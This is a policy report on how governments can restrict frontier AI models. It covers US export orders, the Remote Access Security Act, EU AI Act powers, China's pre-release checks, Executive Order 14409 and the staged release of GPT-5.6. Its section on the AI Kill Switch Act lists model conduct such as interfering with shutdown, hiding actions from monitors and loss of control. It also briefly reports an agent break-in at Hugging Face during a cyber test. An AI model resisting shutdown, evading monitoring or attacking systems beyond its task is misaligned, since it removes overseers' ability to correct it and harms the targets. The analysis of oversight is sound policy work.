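The argument probably works for giving foreigners the weights, may work for sending them attack code, and is weak for ordinary use. Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible", but he wrote three days after the order and before the letter became public. He also doubted that remote use of a model is an export.

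### Other routes the government could have taken

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the abilities that concern it in technical terms and put models that have them in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list. Developers would then know what the government objects to. This would settle whether a model is controlled technology, but not whether using it over the internet counts as releasing it.

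The 2018 Act also lets the government control what Americans do to help foreign military intelligence services, even if they export nothing. BIS wrote rules under this power in January 2021. If officials knew that the GRU was using Fable 5, they might be able to forbid Anthropic from serving the GRU without classifying each answer as an export. But the power concerns help for those services, so it would be a poor basis for cutting off hundreds of millions of other people.

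Sanctions law also covers more than exports, and the Treasury Department already uses it to ban some cloud services for Russia. However, sanctions law has its own protection for informational materials and no close equivalent of a letter that suddenly imposes a licence requirement on one company.

A court may never rule on the June order. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that the protection for informational materials applied. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government has a good argument that the court has nothing left to decide.

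### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS some of the power it claimed. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. Remote access means that a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

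The bill covers any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, so it could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco who uses a model running on a server in Virginia. One of its sponsors told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text contains no such limit.

If this version became law, the government would no longer have to argue that a chatbot's answer releases the model. It would still have to show that the model is an item that export law covers. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

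The bill is also evidence that current law does not cover remote access. Its author, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access", which he called a major loophole. Five months later the administration acted as if they did apply. Officials can reply that Congress sometimes passes bills to clarify powers an agency already has. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* takes roughly this view, saying that current controls do not "clearly" cover rented computing. But BIS had said for years that it did not control such services, so the administration would have to explain why BIS was wrong.

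The Senate was still considering its version on July 30, and Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier attempt stalled in the Senate in 2024. IAPS argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If senators keep a definition aimed at rented chips, the law might not apply to a finished model like Fable 5.

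### The encryption cases of the 1990s

The US government has used export law to restrict software before. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department, which then treated encryption as a weapon, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government was restricting his speech.

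Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing system left officials too much discretion, lacked firm deadlines and gave applicants no proper way to challenge a refusal in court.

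But the court withdrew the decision that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The trial court dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. In 2000, another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but did not decide whether the export rules violated that protection.

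Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the debates that followed these lawsuits established that governments can control code. In practice the government controls some encryption software, but the courts never finally decided how far that control may extend.

The cases help Anthropic only in part. Bernstein wanted to publish something others could read, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells a service. The government would also say it objects to what the model does, not to any ideas it expresses, and courts have given officials more freedom to regulate what software does. A speech claim would be stronger for the model's answers, which people read. The panel's complaints about procedure are also relevant, since Lutnick restricted the models "until further notice" without published criteria.

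The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* also contains a separate definition of what counts as exporting encryption software, which covers object code as well as source code. The bureau could write a similar definition for AI models, and developers would then at least know the rule before releasing a model.

### Express powers in the European Union

The EU AI Act does not depend on treating a chatbot's answer as an export. It gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models on the EU market, enforceable since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission, through its AI Office, can proceed as follows:

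1. It asks the developer for documents and information (Article 91).
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself (Article 92). It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can hire independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
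3. It can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make those promises binding.
4. It can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
5. It can fine a developer that refuses (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

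Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" these measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request. The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion would be €600 million. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or recall a model if it finds the measure "necessary and appropriate". To demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission also needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer could argue that it makes little sense to require less evidence for a recall than for a new safeguard, and the courts might agree.

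If Amazon's researchers had reported their jailbreak to the European Commission, it could have demanded the technical details and tested Fable 5, but it would have had to state its legal basis and reasons when demanding access. This would probably have been slower than the US order, which is a drawback if an attack is imminent. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, so there is little precedent for how quickly it would act or how much proof it would want.

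### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A government does not always need a law about AI to restrict an AI system. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people. ChatGPT had leaked some users' data ten days before the order.

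ChatGPT cannot answer people in Italy without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked Italian users, although the authority had not ordered it to switch the chatbot off. In April the authority said that to return, OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to that use, ask users to confirm their age and plan a better age check. OpenAI made the initial changes and restored ChatGPT on April 28, after about four weeks.

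This suspension was easier to end than Anthropic's in June 2026 because its conditions were published, whereas Anthropic had to work out in private talks what officials wanted. The Italian authority also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, but the dispute did not affect whether Italians could use ChatGPT.

The authority got less cooperation from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the reply completely insufficient. On January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and set no end date.

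DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could still run it on their own computers, unaffected by an order about how DeepSeek handles data. Privacy law is also poorly suited to addressing the danger that worried US officials, since a model can be excellent at hacking even if its developer handles users' data properly.

### China's assessment before release

China's main check on generative AI comes before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most general-purpose chatbots. The rules do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

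A filing works more like a licence than a notification, because a company waits for the authorities to accept it before opening the service to everyone. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, after it got approval. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services.

Official guidance from 2024 tells companies how to test their models. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of at least 500 that it should answer. The second test is useful because it prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. But many of the forbidden subjects are political, so passing does not show that a model is safe in the sense that concerned the US government.

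Companies can prepare for a check that comes before release, and customers do not lose a tool they already rely on. But every new service has to wait, including harmless ones, and a government can use the same procedure to keep out opinions it dislikes.

### US states and the AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known state laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish information. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have gone further by banning developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and no longer contains the ban.

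California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not expressly give any official the power to take a model offline. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

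In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work. This kind of law bans a particular use and leaves the model available for everything else. It works best when officials can recognise the forbidden use, which is easier for a therapy app than for a request to repair some code.

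The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further by requiring large developers to be able to cut off users or shut down their models. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The act is a federal bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, although Slaughter and May counts it among more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures.

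The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident could be:

- a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

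The action must be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The secretary probably could not have used this power against Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some safeguards, but nobody had reported any damage, and the model was following its user's instructions. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing", so it might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face that same month, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test. OpenAI's critics could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents attack another company.

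In other cases the bill may be too broad. A model that hides one trivial action from a monitor would meet the definition of a covered incident, even if it did no harm. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown, but the secretary would decide what is proportionate, at least until a court ruled.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But the bill's printed text is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so Lieu must have been working on it already. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection. He doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he fears companies would do the minimum the law requires instead of competing on safety.

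Supporters compare the requirement to brakes. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, argues in *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by Rep. Lieu's office, that developers who can monitor and shut down their systems will be able to release them faster and win more customers. Thierer's point about speed is a good reason to expect little from the secretary's orders, but it is a weaker objection to making companies build the switch, because the company will usually notice a problem first and can use the switch without waiting for an order.

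## Delays, customer caps and conditions

A government with clear legal powers still has to decide what kind of restriction to impose. Officials can shut a model down, delay it for testing, limit who uses it, or let everyone use it on certain conditions. The table lists seven forms of limit, roughly in order of how much legitimate use they stop.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Need it leaves unmet | Enforcement | How it ends |
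|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Further misuse through the developer's service | Everyone's, including defenders' | Legal order with penalties | Overseer withdraws the order |
| Review period before release | Release of a model whose dangers a test could have found | Everyone's, for as long as the review lasts | Licensing law, or a request the developer accepts | Deadline passes or testers finish |
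| Cap on the number of users | Mass misuse before defenders are ready | That of users outside the cap | Developer restricts accounts | Overseer or developer raises the cap |
| Approval of each customer | Access by organisations that officials distrust | That of small, new or foreign organisations that officials don't know | Developer serves only names on a list | General release |
| Required safeguards | Specified kinds of misuse | Legitimate work that resembles misuse | Tests before release and after each change | Overseer relaxes the standard |
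| Cap on computing or usage | Long automated attacks, copying through distillation | Large defensive scans, heavy research use | Developer meters each account | Overseer raises the cap |
| Duty to monitor and report | Repeated or spreading misuse, but not the first attack | Very little, though users lose some privacy | Audits, fines for silence | Law or agreement expires |

How restrictive these limits are depends on their details. A cap of a million users would hardly matter, but an approval process that cleared one customer a month would be almost as restrictive as a recall. Governments can also combine limits. In June 2026, for example, US officials wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small number of customers at first, and they wanted to approve each one.

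A recall takes away a model that people already use. It stops further misuse through the developer's service, but attackers keep any details of flaws or working exploits they have already obtained from the model. A review before release is less disruptive because nobody depends on the model yet, but testers have only a few weeks to find problems that the public may take months to discover.

A customer cap reduces the number of accounts that somebody could steal or abuse, whoever owns them. Approving each customer keeps out suspicious organisations but does little about individuals within the approved ones. A bank may have thousands of employees, and officials worry about rogue insiders as well as spies and criminals, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

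Safeguards let a developer serve the general public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of them. OpenAI trains the model to refuse forbidden requests, and classifiers check its answers as it writes them. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI may then look at the user's other conversations, which helps it tell a persistent attacker from a security worker who asks similar questions. The company warned that the system would sometimes block or slow down legitimate work. OpenAI chose these safeguards itself, but an overseer can also make safeguards a condition of release, as happened when Fable 5 returned.

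Usage caps work best against attacks that need a lot of computing. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a web browser in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI allowed it up to 41 hours and 64 helper agents. An attack that used all 64 agents for the full 41 hours would take about 2,600 agent-hours. If each account got 100 agent-hours a week, an attacker who wanted to finish within a week would need 27 accounts, and opening that many might attract attention. But a security team scanning a large program would hit the same cap and need an exemption, so somebody would again have to decide which customers to trust.

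Of these limits, reporting duties burden users the least, but they also do the least to prevent harm. They mainly help officials and other developers respond to the next attack. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Developers can also accept outside monitoring without a law. On December 3, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

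### Executive Order 14409

Most of the American argument about reviews and early users goes back to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Officials had considered stricter versions, including a formal government review of all new models, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May, citing the New York Times. Some officials preferred to give the government first access without any power to block a release, and the final order is close to that. It also gives the government less time than the 90-day review planned earlier, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

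Section 3 of the White House text sets out the procedure:

1. **The threshold.** Agencies develop a classified test of cyber skill and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
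2. **Early access.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. **Early users.** The developer and the government can together select the trusted partners who get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and to protect critical infrastructure.

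The second step is a review of up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, although several news reports describe it as a 30-day review before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. But section 3 sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days without anyone departing from the order.

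The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, so a full 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead that defenders rely on. The government can spend the time repairing its own systems, which section 2 of the order directs agencies to prioritise, but banks and water companies would have to wait. Section 2 also directs the civilian cybersecurity agency to make covered models easier to get, where appropriate, for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

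The promise that officials quote most often is in section 3(c), which states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later described this as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it establishes only that section 3 does not create a licensing power. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department could require an export licence for Fable 5 ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order, so a developer could not have relied on section 3(c) in court.

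Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a general licensing system unless an existing statute authorized it or Congress passed a new one. If so, Trump gave up very little power in section 3(c).

The Congressional Research Service sees practical gaps in the voluntary approach. Major developers could decline to take part, the threshold could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Agencies would also collect sensitive details about the most powerful models and store them in federal systems, giving hackers a reason to attack those systems. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse it must set up to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

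### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before any of these procedures existed. It had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, roughly as long as the order envisages. Axios reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

On Wednesday, June 24, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Two White House offices made the formal request to limit the model's release. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this now happened to "models of that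 caliber".

Altman told his staff on Thursday that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a report by The Information that Gold cites in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. On Friday OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies.

The government's request explains the customer list better than OpenAI's own caution does. Altman wrote on X that the company had been planning an open launch and called the change "bad news", although OpenAI presented the phased release in its launch post partly as a precaution, because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. Altman's memo also suggests that officials had a real say. OpenAI wrote in the post only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds more like giving notice than asking permission.

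TechCentral quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Testing can find problems that the developer can fix, whereas an organisation that officials leave off a customer list may not learn why, or how to get on it.

The evidence of danger was mixed. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, about matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "Critical" level.

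The restriction also applied to the cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so keeping Terra from the public may have prevented little harm. But officials had some reason to include it, because OpenAI reported that all three models did much better on a test of hacking skill when allowed to reason for longer.

Over the next two weeks, the Commerce Department's testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI said the same night that it would launch all three models that Thursday, and it began expanding the preview worldwide in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The general release came 13 days after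 the limited one, on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. It is hard to judge whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer, because neither the source nor the official named anything the extra tests found.

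### Who picks the early users

A week after the general release, CNBC reported that the administration was taking full control over who gets early access. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would require companies to get Washington's approval before including partners in a model's launch. The requirement would cover Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for cyber defenders. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treats the change as already in force.

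The White House again replied that it does not approve releases and that companies deal with it voluntarily. The evidence for Gold Eagle's powers comes from CNBC's anonymous sources, and the articles that repeat their claims add little independent support. Almost three weeks after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Quartz also wrote that the model was still restricted. Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. If this is the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, officials have given it a much larger job, since the order mentions only coordinating work on software flaws.

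Officials had chosen users before. In June, Anthropic could bring back Mythos 5 only for the approximately 100 organisations that Lutnick had named. That restriction was a legal condition of an export order, while the one on GPT-5.6 was based only on a request. The White House's statement that companies decide the scope of their releases does not fit either case well.

There are good reasons to involve officials. They may know from intelligence that a harmless-looking customer has ties to a foreign government. They can also put a small electricity company ahead of a large software firm because more people would suffer if hackers shut down the electricity company. Developers, by contrast, have tended to give early access to large corporate customers, who are also the most profitable.

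But officials have interests too. In April the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview partly to protect the government's own use of it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Such favoritism would be difficult to detect because nobody has published the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

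Developers still choose at least some of the customers themselves. Applications to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, go to the company. Anthropic may consult US officials about the most sensitive tier, but it evidently does not refer every applicant to them.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

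People familiar with the meeting have described some of the framework's contents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. Officials from several agencies run the review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The developer's own employees may also face limits on using it.

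Reviewing a nearly finished model gives more useful results, because a developer can change a model's behaviour a great deal in the last months of work. But by then the company has spent most of the money and may have announced a release date. It has little time to fix any serious problem the reviewers find.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and argued that the country cannot regulate such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, made a similar complaint, as did Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less regulation and fears an arbitrary licensing system. By September, groups from the left and right had formed a coalition to demand publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,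 2026).

An attacker would gain little from knowing who runs the review, how long it lasts or how a company appeals, so the case for secret test questions does not justify hiding these rules. A developer needs to know them to plan a launch. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, focuses more on politics and argues that a classified threshold takes the question of who may use these models out of public debate.

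Smaller companies are at a particular disadvantage because the largest developers have seen the rules and many of their competitors have not. Nolan found that even companies working with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them. Leaving these models out could help their developers catch up by sparing them a review. But customers may prefer a closed model if they think the government has approved it.

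OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, when the framework was a month old. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", so it very likely met the NSA's threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked OpenAI to make separate versions for the public and for vetted security workers, helped choose those workers, or used their full 30 days, because OpenAI might have acted the same way on its own.

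Google had also given the government access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release in July, according to Forlini. Officials had not yet finished the framework, so developers were already submitting models without it.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks whether developers that take part can still share their models with other governments. If American reviewers insisted on exclusive access to a model for 30 days, the UK AI Security Institute would have less time to find dangers the Americans had missed.

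### Is a request voluntary if an export order might follow?

OpenAI could have ignored the White House's request without breaking any law. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let the Commerce Department's centre test their models since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do the same this year. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, takes this as evidence that the government can get what it needs without coercion.

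The timing partly supports this view. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. In return, OpenAI also got the government's stated support for a broad launch soon, provided the extra tests raised no concerns. Companies often accept inconvenient requests from a government they will have to deal with again, and most people would not call that coercion.

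Critics reply that OpenAI had seen only two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that argued. The Center for American Progress calls the export order against Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more conservative position. When Trump signed the June order, its author had predicted that the voluntary programme would really be an involuntary approval system, and he considered the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases proof. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say more cautiously that participation may turn out to be close to mandatory in practice.

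American courts have drawn this line in free speech cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the gun-rights group. It held unanimously that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it to punish or suppress speech. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

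By these standards, the GPT-5.6 request is a close case. Nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI, and the company described its decision as the best route to a broad release. But Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier, personally spoke to Altman, and his department could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter. The comparison is also limited because it is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

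Developers were submitting models for testing long before anybody threatened them, and Altman defended the practice even while complaining, so that part of the arrangement looks voluntary. The customer list does not look voluntary, because OpenAI had planned an open launch, said publicly that it disliked the alternative, and had an obvious reason to fear refusing.

Officials could make the claim more believable by promising not to treat a refusal as evidence that a model is dangerous. A developer could then turn down a customer list without risking its product. Officials could still restrict a model if tests or other evidence showed a serious risk.

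Under a truly voluntary system, a developer with weak safeguards is the most likely to decline a review because it has the most to lose from one. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create an open, temporary power to impose such restrictions, which would at least make clear when a company has to obey.

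### A comparison with restricted drugs

Before the June order, some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", meaning approval before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a less familiar power that is closer to the idea of trusted partners. Since 2007 it has been able to approve a dangerous but useful drug on condition that the manufacturer follows a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The mildest strategies only require the manufacturer to inform doctors or patients, while the strictest ones limit who may prescribe, dispense and receive the drug.

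Isotretinoin, which treats severe acne but causes birth defects, is an example of a product supplied under strict conditions. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all register with a system, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Pharmacists need the system's authorisation to dispense the drug and can supply at most 30 days' worth at a time. Any patient who meets the conditions can get it. By contrast, GPT-5.6's early users had to be on a list, and there were no published conditions that other companies could meet to gain access.

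The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab had a history rather like Fable 5's. Its manufacturers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Many patients had no equally good treatment and wanted the drug back. The FDA let it return in June 2006 under a programme that requires doctors, infusion centres and patients to enrol and staff to check for warning signs before each dose. The suspension lasted 16 months, compared with 18 days for Fable 5, but afterwards everyone knew the conditions on the drug's use.

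The law behind REMS also takes account of patients' need for a drug. The strictest conditions must be proportionate to the specific risk and must not unduly burden patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from medical care. Manufacturers must periodically assess whether the strategy works, and the FDA can end it. In 2025 the agency ended the programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, after deciding that the programme was no longer needed to keep patients safe. Executive Order 14409 has no similar limit on burden and does not require anyone to review a restriction once it is in place.

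In December 2021 a badly planned change to the isotretinoin REMS locked out many patients and pharmacies. Some makers of brand-name drugs also used restricted distribution as an excuse not to sell samples to generic competitors, who needed them for testing, until 2019, when Congress gave those competitors a right to sue. Large AI developers could likewise gain from a trusted-partner system that their smaller rivals cannot easily enter.

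The comparison works best for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can register users, record their requests and cut them off. In some ways the developer knows more than a pharmacist, who cannot see what a patient does with the pills. But harm from a model is harder to trace than harm from a drug. If isotretinoin injures somebody, a doctor can usually find out that the patient took it. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, let alone which one, so an overseer would have much less evidence for deciding whether to tighten or relax the conditions.

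The comparison with drugs fails once somebody has copied the model's weights. Stolen pills run out, and a manufacturer can ask pharmacies to return unsold stock, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using it indefinitely and make more copies at almost no cost. The developer cannot see what people do with those copies or switch them off. For an open-weight model, officials' only good opportunity to intervene is therefore before release.

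Yet by Nolan's account, the White House framework covers closed models but not open-weight ones, even though the government couldn't recall open-weight models after release. One defence is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, who have little reason to submit them to the NSA. A review would then mostly delay American open-weight models while the Chinese ones stayed available.

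## Weighing the limit against the need

When officials believe that a model is dangerous but that somebody needs it, they could decide whether to limit it by adding up the gains and losses, asking whether the limit is proportionate, or setting a minimum level of safety that no need can override. These methods can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

### What each decision rule asks

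In a *cost-benefit comparison*, the overseer estimates the harm a limit would prevent and the benefits it would take away, in the same units, and imposes the limit only if the harm is greater. Uncertain harms count in proportion to their probability, so a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage counts as $100 million. Officials have to state their assumptions, which lets other people check them. But the result can depend on a guess about how many attackers there are, and a shareholder's loss counts the same as a hospital patient's unless officials give them different weights.

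*Proportionality* is a test that European and Canadian courts use to judge restrictions on people's rights. A limit is justified only if it works, no milder limit would work as well, and the loss is proportionate to the gain. An overseer using this test has to look for alternatives, which is easy to forget when comparing a single limit with doing nothing.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unlikely to work as written. R Street points out that Anthropic did not ask users their nationality, that anyone can fake a location, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. The total shutdown that followed did prevent misuse of the models through Anthropic's service. But officials could have set a milder limit, at least for Mythos 5, by exempting from the start the roughly 100 named organisations that got it back two weeks later.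 They might reply that they needed the two weeks to check the list.

A *safety floor* is a minimum level of safety that a model must meet, no matter who needs it. Officials refuse any model below the floor and consider need only for models that meet it. Under a cost-benefit comparison, by contrast, a large enough need could justify releasing almost any model.

### The floor in nuclear law

American nuclear law has a floor of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make sure that power plants give the public "adequate protection", and lets it demand further safety measures. In 1985 the commission adopted a rule on *backfits*, the changes it orders to plants it has already licensed. A backfit had to be worth its cost unless it was needed to prevent undue risk, but the commission said it would still weigh costs when deciding whether to tighten its definition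 of undue risk.

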